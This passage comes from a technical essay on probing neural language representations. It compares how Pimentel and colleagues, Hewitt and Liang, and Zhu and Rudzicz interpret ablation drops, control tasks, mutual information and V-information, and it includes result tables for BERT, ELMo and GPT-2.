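| Context, hesitant full probe | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Context, overconfident full probe | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

In the last case, the full probe tags 90% of the corpus correctly and the reduced probe about 75%, so removing A lowers accuracy by about 15 points, but removing A appears to help when the effect is measured in bits. Accuracy gives the better answer here, but it may not in other cases, and no formula like the one above connects it to mutual information.

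### A test in which the true answer is zero

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) made fitting errors measurable by generating the labels themselves. They studied whether a probe can predict that an image classifier's answer is correct. B is the classifier's confidence in its answer, and A describes how the network routed the image through its layers. They kept the real values of A and B from six trained networks but replaced the real labels with random ones whose probability depended only on B, so A adds exactly zero bits of information about the labels once B is known.

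An MLP probe with one hidden layer nevertheless showed a statistically reliable benefit from A in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a linear probe never did. The cause was the early-stopping option in the software library the researchers used, which keeps the version of the MLP with the best validation *accuracy*, although the comparison scores the probes by cross-entropy. In a smaller set of comparisons, they trained every probe for 100 passes through the data and changed only the rule for choosing which version to keep. The version of the reduced probe that was kept had trained for 18 passes on average when selected by accuracy and 56 when selected by cross-entropy. For the full probe, the averages were 37 and 42.

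Liang and colleagues measured the reduced probe's fitting error directly by comparing the probe with the rule that generated the labels. The error was 0.038 bits when they selected by accuracy and 0.001 bits when they selected by cross-entropy. Selecting by cross-entropy also cut the number of false benefits in the smaller set from 50 out of 120 to none.

The repaired comparison was then too insensitive. They planted a real signal worth about 0.007 bits in A, and the comparison missed it in all 20 runs in each of two settings. The average measured benefit was still negative. Both problems follow from the formula. The full probe's error was small, but large enough to cancel an even smaller signal.

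### Estimates for BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain for multilingual BERT, using corpora that linguists had annotated in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with random depths, widths and dropout rates, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on the test set.

They used two main control functions. One looks up the word's vector in fastText, an older system that learns one vector per word from a large body of text, using the letter sequences inside words. The other, called one-hot, gives each word its own random vector, which training then adjusts along with the probe. They also ran both comparisons on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. All figures below are in bits. Some gains differ by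 0.01 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.

| Language | Training words (tags) | BERT cross-entropy (tags) | fastText cross-entropy (tags) | Gain over fastText (tags) | Gain over one-hot (tags) | Gain over fastText (dependency labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
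| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
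| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

For part-of-speech tags, BERT gains over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of what contextual vectors contain. Dependency labels depend more on context, and for them BERT gains in every language. The largest gain, 0.55 bits in English, is only 12% of the uncertainty about the labels.

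The negative gains can't be amounts of information. Someone who has BERT's vector can work out the word and look up its fastText vector, so BERT's vector can't leave them worse informed about the tag. By the formula, a gain of −0.13 in Turkish means that the BERT probe's fitting error exceeds the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits, and by more if context helps at all. Over a third of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits of cross-entropy must therefore be fitting error, even though it was the best of 50 probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning, from a finite training set, to recover from BERT's vectors what the control provides directly.

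Limited training data can't be the only cause, because Marathi has the smallest corpus and a positive gain, although that gain is very uncertain with only 412 test words. Turkish, Finnish, Basque and Tamil all mark a good deal of grammar with suffixes, which fastText may capture easily because it uses letter sequences. But Korean also has many suffixes, and BERT gains 0.27 bits there.

The one-hot results contain larger errors in the other direction. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) observe in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that fastText vectors and random word vectors have the same true mutual information with the label, since both identify the word. The two gains in each row for part-of-speech tags should therefore be equal, but in English they are 0.16 and 0.41 bits. The 0.25-bit difference comes entirely from the one-hot probe fitting worse than the fastText probe,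 probably because it can only guess the tags of words that were not in its training data.

Some of the measured gains over one-hot are larger than the true gain could be. In Turkish, the fastText probe shows that knowing the word leaves at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty about its tag. Context can't remove more uncertainty than that, yet the measured gain over one-hot is 0.52 bits. In Tamil, the limit is 0.47 bits and the measured gain is 0.99. Even with 50 probes per estimate, a drop in performance can be more than twice the most information the removed features could have added.

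A negative drop at least shows that the estimate is wrong. The gain of 0.09 bits over fastText in Urdu may contain an error as large as the one in Turkish, with no sign of it. Context adds more than 0.09 bits if BERT's vectors are harder to fit in Urdu too, and less if the fastText probe fits worse.

An ablation should be somewhat less prone to negative results than these comparisons. The full probe also receives B, so it could in principle give A zero weight and do as well as the reduced probe. A negative drop can therefore arise only from imperfect training, not from a probe too simple to recover B from A. Liang and colleagues' measurements show that imperfect training can be enough to cause one.

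### Theorem 1 and its assumption

Better probes would bring the measured gain closer to the true one. But Pimentel and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the true value much less interesting. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes for it. Their Theorem 1 states that BERT(S) has exactly as much information about the label as S does:

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y;S)

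The first inequality holds because BERT computes the vectors from the sentence and so can't add information. The second holds because BERT⁻¹ computes the sentence from the vectors and so can't add information either. Since the chain begins and ends with the same quantity, all the quantities in it are equal. Looking for syntax in BERT can therefore never find more than was already in the text, and Pimentel et al. call the search "nonsensical" under their own definition.

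The proof requires BERT⁻¹ to exist, so Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in different sentences, or at different positions in one sentence, get the same contextual vector. They call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so a coincidence would be infinitely improbable. They set aside the limited precision of numbers stored on a computer.

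This argument shows only that enough different vectors are available, which would be equally true of a network that gave every word the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, different texts get different vectors in decoder-only transformers, language models in which each word's vector depends only on the text up to that point. For any two different texts, the distance between their final vectors is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because they can construct weights that separate the two texts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

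Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, where each word's vector also depends on the words after it, and it can fail if the network's numbers are rounded coarsely. Still, the proof makes the uniqueness assumption much more credible than the counting argument did.

If a single BERT vector identifies the whole sentence, a perfect probe on BERT would measure I(Y;S|W), the information that the sentence S gives about the tag Y beyond what the word W gives. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and not of BERT. An untrained network with random weights would give the same value if its vectors also uniquely identified the sentence.

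Suppose that A and B are a word's vectors at two contextual layers of the same network. If B identifies the sentence, it determines everything that the network computes from the sentence, including A. Then I(Y;A|B) is zero, and any drop from removing A is due only to a difference in fitting error. A drop can reflect additional mutual information only if B lacks some information about the input, as a fixed word vector does.

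Garg applies the inequality behind the theorem by treating the best possible prediction from the full input as a ceiling on a probe's score. One of his tests uses a transformer that combines the results of several scientific studies and has to infer how much the studies truly differ. B is the sampling variance that each study reports, and A is the network's representation. The target depends on both the true differences between studies and the sampling variance. Adding A to a probe on B raised the share of variance explained by 0.58 on familiar data, but by only 0.31 on a new kind of data.

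The figure was smaller because the largest possible improvement had fallen from 0.62 to 0.33, as the new data contained less information about the target. By Garg's calculation, the probe recovered about 95% of the possible improvement in both cases. A researcher who compares drops across datasets without such a ceiling can mistake a change in the data for a change in the network, in this case a deteriorated representation.

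### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their own result, granting that work like Hewitt and Liang's can be read as asking whether BERT makes syntax easier to extract than a plain sequence of words does. They leave the definition of ease to others, but argue that the number of layers in a probe is an inadequate measure, since an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough. The amount of training data also matters. To learn a control function that gives every word a random vector, a probe would need to see every word in the vocabulary.

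This concession limits the advice always to use the best probe. The advice is right for estimating mutual information, and the formula for the drop holds whether or not mutual information is worth estimating. But as the probes approach perfection, the estimate approaches a number that doesn't depend on which network produced the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probing to estimate.

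Pimentel and Cotterell later pointed out that the 2020 analysis applies in practice only if a probe matches the true probabilities after a finite amount of training. They propose measuring how much a learner gains from a representation after seeing a given amount of data. This gain can be negative. For example, a learner might expect two independent fair coins to match two times out of three. Without seeing the first coin, the learner gives the second even odds, for a log loss of 1 bit. After seeing it, the learner puts ⅔ on the matching side but is right only half of the time, so the average log loss rises to 1.085 bits. The mutual information is zero, but the learner's gain is −0.085 bits.

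The same thing happened with real representations. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes for English dependency labels on very few examples, the probes using vectors from BERT and two related models predicted worse than a baseline using only the frequency of each label, because they had overfitted to the high-dimensional vectors. FastText vectors helped even with little data. In part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors were much less useful than fastText vectors when the probes had little training data, but nearly as useful when they had enough, as expected if both contain the same information.

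## Zhu and Rudzicz on whether the two controls are equivalent

In November 2020 Zhu and Rudzicz replied to both papers. They accept Pimentel and colleagues' goal of estimating I(Y;R), but they defend Hewitt and Liang's question about whether the representation or the probe explains a high score. They also argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. Both arguments start from the formula for a probe's cross-entropy, rearranged to include the mutual information:

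cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + fitting error

### Two reasons for a low cross-entropy

H(Y) depends on neither the representation nor the probe. According to Zhu and Rudzicz, cross-entropy can therefore be low either because R contains a lot of information about Y or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. They equate the first cause with the representation encoding the property and the second with the probe learning the task, and conclude that the dichotomy is valid.

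The best probe on BERT's English vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Suppose a probe on another representation has a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits. That representation might leave 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the tag, with the probe fitted perfectly. Or it might leave only 0.10 bits, with the probe's fitting error adding the other 0.30, in which case it contains more information about the tag than anyone has shown BERT's vectors to contain. We can't determine which is true from the two scores alone.

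But Pimentel and colleagues call the dichotomy false, because even a well-fitted probe can't reach a low cross-entropy unless the representation is informative. They add in a footnote that they assume Hewitt and Liang meant an exclusive "or". Zhu and Rudzicz defend a non-exclusive "or", so the two papers contradict each other less than their wording suggests. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the information must be there when a single probe scores well. But an ablation always compares two scores, and Zhu and Rudzicz are right that a difference between scores may come from the probes.

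The equation also does not address part of Hewitt and Liang's concern. Word identity contributes to I(Y;R), so a probe that memorises words can have a small fitting error on a highly informative representation even if the network never computed anything about parts of speech. Zhu and Rudzicz rightly distinguish the original network learning the task from the probe learning it, but neither term of their equation measures what the network learned.

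### The argument that the controls are equivalent

Selectivity is a difference in accuracy, so Zhu and Rudzicz first redefine it as the cross-entropy on the control task minus the cross-entropy on the real task. Let C be the random label that the control task gives to a word. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Apply the equation to both tasks and subtract. The difference is I(Y;R) − I(C;R) + H(C) − H(Y) + control fitting error − real fitting error.
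2. H(C) and H(Y) are constants, because they depend only on how common each label is.
3. The control labels are random, so they are independent of R, and I(C;R) is constant too. (It is zero for independent variables.)
4. Selectivity in bits therefore equals I(Y;R), plus a constant, plus the control fitting error minus the real fitting error.

The error in the measured gain has the same form, but it involves the probe on the control function's output instead of the probe on the control task. Both criteria are therefore accurate when the probe fits its real and control tasks about equally well.

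In an appendix they subtract one criterion's error from the other's. With the same training settings, the probe on the real task should fit equally well in both experiments, so its error cancels. They then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation and that the control function's output is independent of the true labels. They also assume that the control probes' predictions ignore their input. Two terms remain, which measure how closely each control probe matches the overall frequencies of its labels. Zhu and Rudzicz call these terms irrelevant because they depend only on the randomisation and the label distributions. (The appendix reverses the signs of the main text's error terms, which makes no difference to the argument.)

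Even these leftover terms depend partly on the probe. A large network that overfits random labels will predict their frequencies badly on new text, while a small or heavily regularised one may predict them well.

### Why neither control is independent

The independence assumption is false for Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the word type determines the label. Anyone who can recover the word from its vector R and knows the label assigned to that word also knows the control label C. The mutual information I(C;R) is then H(C), its maximum, rather than zero.

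Researchers train and test the control probe on the same draw of labels, so the assumption has to hold under that draw. It isn't enough that nobody could have guessed the labels from the vectors beforehand. If C were independent of R given those labels, no probe could beat always guessing the most common label, but an MLP on ELMo's first layer reaches 92.8%.

Gain has the opposite problem. The control function's output is independent of Y only if the function destroys all information about the tags, but Pimentel and colleagues' functions keep the word. In English, a probe on fastText vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits, so those vectors still contain at least 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of tag information, or 89%. The measured gain is 0.16 bits, whereas I(Y;R) is at least 3.38, so a criterion that estimates I(Y;R) can't be interchangeable with one that estimates gain.

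The toy corpus of "love" and "music" shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that R contains both the word and the context feature, so that it determines every tag, and that every probe fits perfectly. The table gives the two criteria under independent controls and under controls that depend on word type.

| Controls | Selectivity (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as assumed | 0.81 | 0.81 |
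| Based on word type, as in the original papers | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, each occurrence of a word gets a new random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the control function returns only noise. Neither control probe can do better than 0.81 bits, and both criteria equal I(Y;R). In the second row, the control probe looks up each word's random label without error, so selectivity is zero. The control function leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about "love", so the gain is 0.5 bits.

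If R identifies the word, selectivity in bits equals the fitting error on the control task minus the entire cross-entropy on the real task. A perfect probe has no fitting error, so its selectivity would never be positive. This suits Hewitt and Liang, who want probes that fail to memorise, but it makes selectivity a poor estimate of I(Y;R).

### Choosing a probe for one representation

The false assumptions matter less when a researcher compares probes on one representation. I(Y;R), I(C;R) and the entropies are then the same for every probe, so they can't change the ranking, whatever their values. Selectivity ranks the probes by the fitting error on the control minus the fitting error on the real task, and gain does the same with its own control.

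The two rankings agree only if the two control errors rise and fall together. One is a probe's error in predicting random labels assigned to words, and the other is its error in predicting real tags from word vectors. Both tasks require learning something about individual words, so some agreement is likely, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

Zhu and Rudzicz recommend a control for choosing probes that better approximate I(Y;R), and call cross-entropy on the real task insufficient. Their equation implies that it is sufficient, because on any one representation the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy also has the lowest fitting error. Adding a control can make the choice worse. Suppose probe 1 has a fitting error of 0.05 bits on the real tags and 0.10 on the control, while probe 2 has 0.15 and 0.60. Probe 2's selectivity is 0.40 bits higher, although its estimate of I(Y;R) is 0.10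 bits further from the true value.

Pimentel and colleagues avoid this problem because they tune each probe separately and never use gain to choose one. Zhu and Rudzicz adapted the method by using gain to select training settings and giving both probes the same settings.

### Comparing two representations

An ablation compares the representation (A,B) with the representation B, so terms that depend on the representation no longer cancel. H(Y) and H(C) still do. What remains of the change in selectivity, measured in bits, is

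drop on real task − drop on control task = I(Y;A|B) − I(C;A|B) + differences in fitting error

The term I(C;A|B) is the information about word identity that A adds to B, counting only what affects the random labels. It is zero if B already determines the word, and it can be large otherwise. In the toy corpus, let A be the word's identity and let B be a constant. Removing A loses 0.31 bits about the real tags. If the control task labels "love" a noun and "music" a verb, removing A loses one bit about the control labels. The real-tag loss minus the control loss is −0.69 bits, although A contains 0.31 bits about the real tags.

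Gain behaves differently. Suppose that a researcher measures the gain of both the full and the reduced representation over the same word vectors. The cross-entropy of the control probe then appears in both gains and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves the ordinary drop. A control task can therefore change the result of an ablation where a shared control function can't, so the two controls are not equivalent here. (If the control function is instead the deletion of A, the gain is itself the ablation. Independence would then mean that B contains no information about Y, which is rarely true of features anyone would keep.)

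Even when every representation identifies the word, the control fitting error can change a lot. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo vectors for the 950,028 tagged words in the training set. The table gives their totals in thousands of bits, and the last column is the control total minus the real total.

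| ELMo layer | Control accuracy (%) | Real tags | Control labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 104 |
| 1 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 385 |
| 2 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 509 |

The real tags take the fewest bits to transmit from layer 1. But the difference between the control labels and the real tags is largest at layer 2, because moving from layer 1 to layer 2 adds 142,000 bits for the control labels and only 18,000 for the real tags. Anyone who treated the control code length as constant would interpret layer 2's advantage as information about parts of speech, when most of it comes from random labels being harder to learn there. The difference is a control term minus a real term, as it is with cross-entropies on held-out text, but these code lengths also include the bits needed for the probe.

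Researchers still compare representations by selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it to track what probes can decode from two Pythia language models at 19 points in training. They train a new control probe at each point, which is necessary because the control score may change as the model does. A rise in selectivity could still come from a change in either score, so their additional comparison with raw probe scores is useful.

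### Control tasks on an untrained network

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that control scores depend on the representation. It proposes a probe that uses the language model itself as the classifier. For part-of-speech tagging, the input to GPT-2 is 200 trainable vectors, followed by a sentence and then the word to be tagged. Only the vectors are trained, and GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. The prediction is whichever of 48 special label symbols GPT-2 assigns the highest probability as the continuation. The paper compares this probe with a linear probe and an MLP, and also tests all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

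| Probe | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, control (%) | Selectivity | Random weights, real tags (%) | Random weights, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting learns almost nothing from the random network, where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%, which suggests that it learns very little of the task by itself. Yet on the trained network it has lower selectivity than the linear probe or the MLP, which would suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. If that were true, a probe's accuracy on those labels would be about the same on any representation. But when the network's weights are random instead of trained,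 this accuracy falls by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe.

The prompting result needs some caution because the trainable vectors act through the network's own layers, and a random network's layers compute little that the vectors can use. The MLP and linear probes are separate from the network, so the drops in their scores are better evidence. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the control score as the "baseline extractability of random patterns from the representation", which is consistent with these results.

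Hewitt and Liang found the reverse pattern in ELMo, where the untrained network had the highest control accuracy. This is probably because their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that mix in context, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof for decoder-only transformers implies that the random GPT-2's vectors should still identify each word, so the fall in control accuracy would come from fitting error rather than missing information. Training the probes for only one pass through the data probably increased this error.

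### The correlations

Zhu and Rudzicz tested how well the two criteria agree on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, using vectors from multilingual BERT and tags from an automatic tagger. They trained MLP probes with more than 10,000 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, probe size and length of training, and averaged each result over four random seeds. For every combination they recorded the control-task and control-function differences, each in accuracy and in cross-entropy. They computed Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they show no tendency to agree.

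| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (bits) | Control task: accuracy and bits | Control function: accuracy and bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The first column compares the two criteria. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in this column are about as large as those in the other two, which they call very strong baselines. The correlations in the conference version match the preprint's to four decimal places, and the conclusion is the same.

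Correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 are very low. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the two criteria would rank a random pair of settings in the same order about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so many settings, the correlations are probably not zero, but a researcher who switched from one criterion to the other would often choose a different probe.

The comparison with the baselines doesn't help show that the two controls are equivalent, because the baselines are low too. Measuring the same control in accuracy and in bits gives two nearly unrelated rankings, so being "as similar as accuracy and cross-entropy" is a weak kind of similarity in this experiment. One plausible cause is overconfidence, which can ruin a probe's cross-entropy while leaving its accuracy high. A sweep with no limit on training time for some probes would produce many such cases.

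The table also lacks the comparison most relevant to the equivalence argument, which is between selectivity and gain when both are measured in cross-entropy. The reported correlation is instead between selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded the numbers needed for the direct test but didn't report its result. Even a high correlation in that test would need careful interpretation, because both criteria subtract the same cross-entropy on the real task and so would correlate to some degree regardless of the controls.

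The broad trends in the sweep are better evidence that the two criteria agree. Under both, stopping before 24,000 training steps could hurt, a small weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than probes with no hidden layer. These shared trends are useful practical advice, but they are much weaker than equivalence. Belinkov's survey nevertheless reports that the paper showed the criteria to be "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". The theoretical claim holds only for controls that neither original paper used, and the correlations don't support the empirical one.

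### How the three papers would read a drop

| | Hewitt and Liang | Pimentel and colleagues | Zhu and Rudzicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a probe should measure | Properties of the representation that don't depend on the probe memorising words | I(Y;R), or the gain over a control | I(Y;R) |
| Which probe to use | An accurate one that memorises badly | The one with the lowest cross-entropy | One that does well relative to a control |
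| What to randomise or remove | The labels | Information in the representation | Either |
| Main worry about a drop | A made words easier to identify | The two probes fit unequally well | The two probes fit unequally well |

The three papers disagree more about the solution than about the problem. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The other two papers express the same dependence as a fitting error. All three therefore reject drawing conclusions about the representation directly from a raw score, and call for a controlled comparison.

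They would agree that a drop after removing A is good evidence of information in A only if the probes with and without A extract the information in their inputs about equally well. They would also agree that the size of the drop can't establish this, since a drop of 0.3 bits could occur whether A contained the information or only made it easier to find.

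## Usable information and features that can be computed from the rest

Suppose that A comes from a late layer of a network and B is everything that an earlier layer outputs for the same sentence. I(Y;A|B) is then zero because A can be computed from B, so any drop from removing A is a difference in fitting error. The drop can occur even when both probes are the best of their kind, because the probe without A may be unable to repeat the network's computation.

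### The XOR of two bits

Let b₁ and b₂ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B be the pair (b₁, b₂). The label Y is b₁ XOR b₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. A is a copy of Y that the network has already computed. Y has one bit of entropy and B determines it, so A adds no mutual information with Y beyond what B already provides.

A linear probe on B computes w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c and converts the result into a probability that Y is 1. Neither bit helps by itself, because Y is 1 half of the time whatever value that bit has. When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, the probe gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/2, and no small change to them lowers its cross-entropy. The cross-entropy of a linear probe is a convex function of its weights, so this local minimum is also the global one. The best linear probe on B therefore has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, the same as guessing.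 A probe that also receives A can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large weight on A.

An MLP with two hidden units can compute the XOR of b₁ and b₂ without A. One unit outputs b₁ + b₂ and the other outputs max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1). Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 0, 1 and 0 when the bits sum to 0, 1 and 2 respectively, which is the XOR.

| Probe family | Best cross-entropy on B | Best cross-entropy on A and B | Drop |
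|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP, two hidden units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The drop is less extreme in accuracy. The rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0" is linear and gets three of the four cases right, so losing A costs the most accurate linear rule 25 points.)

### V-entropy and V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. They first fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, which they call a predictive family. The V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that members of the family can reach or approach:

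H_V(Y|B) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[B](Y)]

Here f[B](Y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label after receiving B. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. V-information is the difference:

I_V(B→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B)

The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because Y can be easy to predict from B even when B is hard to predict from Y. Mutual information is the same in both directions.

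Xu and colleagues require the predictor family V to satisfy "optional ignorance". If some member of V makes a certain prediction for one input, V must also contain a member that makes that prediction for every input and when there is no input. Linear probes and MLPs meet this condition because their weights can be zero. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore its input. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it equals R², the share of variance explained, times the variance of Y if V contains linear regressions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size. Many ordinary ablation scores are therefore estimates of V-information.

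*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) gives the name V-entropy gap to the difference between V-entropy and Shannon's conditional entropy. With this gap, a probe's fitting error splits into two parts:

fitting error = V-entropy gap + training error

The gap is the information that even the best probe in the family cannot extract, and the training error is how far the trained probe falls short of that best probe. For the linear probe on b₁ and b₂, the gap is 1 bit and the training error can be zero. More data and better optimisation can reduce only the training error.

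### Why computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate V-information with intercepted encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. For a family of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the plans, but decrypting it creates some. Similarly, linear probes can extract 0 bits about Y from b₁ and b₂, but 1 bit from their XOR.

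The data-processing inequality can fail for V-information. The inequality relies on anyone who has X being able to compute t(X) and then apply a predictor f to the result. For V-information, this works only if the combined predictor, "compute t, then apply f", is itself in V. A predictor that computes an XOR and then applies a linear probe is not itself a linear probe. If t is a linear map and V contains all linear probes, the combined predictor is in V and the inequality holds.

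Xu and colleagues describe their measure, V-information, as violating the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. They agree on the mathematics, in which the inequality holds for mutual information and V-information is a different quantity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure for observers with limited computing power, and computation can also create information under this measure. It counts the structure such an observer can learn and leaves out content that looks random to them, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

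V-information is useful for probing because it can distinguish representations that mutual information can't. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique number. By the reasoning behind Theorem 1, it would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it would be nearly useless to a linear probe.

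### Conditional probing as an input ablation

To measure what one source adds to another, Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to several inputs:

I_V(A→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|A,B)

Their method of estimating this, conditional probing, is an input ablation with a full probe on [B; A] and a reduced probe on [B; 0]. With cross-entropy as the score,

measured drop = I_V(A→Y|B) + training error of reduced probe − training error of full probe

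The formula has the same form as the one for mutual information, but its errors are easier to control. Proving that A adds linearly usable information requires only the best linear probe on B, not the best probe of any kind. Ordinary training can get close to the best linear probe on the training data because the loss is convex.

Hewitt and colleagues use the name baselined probing for the comparison behind Pimentel and colleagues' gain, which scores A alone against B alone. It estimates I_V(A→Y) − I_V(B→Y), which penalises A for lacking anything that B contains. The two methods are related by

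conditional score − baselined score = H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|A,B) = I_V(B→Y|A)

So the conditional score is higher by exactly the amount that the baseline adds to the representation.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using its context-free word vectors as B and each of its two contextual layers in turn as A. The scores are in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, baselined | Layer 2, baselined | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
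|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that layer 1 beats layer 2 on parts of speech because word identity is easier to read from layer 1. Conditional probing gives every probe the word vector, which cuts layer 1's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits with 17 tags. By the relation above, the word vectors add about 0.02 bits to layer 1 and 0.04 to layer 2, as expected if word identity is harder to read from layer 2.

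The remaining lead is small compared with the likely errors. On sentiment, layer 1's conditional score is about 0.01 bits below its baselined score, although in theory it can't be lower. Imperfect training or a limited test sample must therefore have shifted at least one score by about that much, and rounding to two decimals adds further uncertainty.

Hewitt and colleagues found a clearer difference in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers. Baselined probing suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information that fades is mainly what linear probes can already get from the word vectors, and that the rest persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning on the word vectors makes the layers' results more alike for dependency labels, but leaves the trend across layers unchanged for named entities and sentiment.

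Hewitt describes what remains after conditioning as the ambiguous cases in part-of-speech tagging, but the method doesn't quite establish this. If a word vector encodes the usual tag in an XOR-like form, a linear probe on B will miss it. A later layer that makes the tag linearly decodable will then appear to add information, even though it used no context. One remedy is to make B a one-hot vector, with a separate position for each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe can then represent any assignment of tags to words, at least for words that occur in the training data.

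Splitting the drop by word would also help. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses pointwise V-information, a version of the measure for single examples, which can be negative even though the average can't. For an ablation, the corresponding quantity is

log₂ q_full(y) − log₂ q_reduced(y)

where each q is the probability that a probe gives to the correct tag. In the corpus of "love" and "music", with A as context and both probes perfectly fitted, each "love" contributes 1 bit and each "music" contributes nothing. If much of a real drop came from words that only ever have one tag, context would be a poor explanation.

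### The result depends on the probe family

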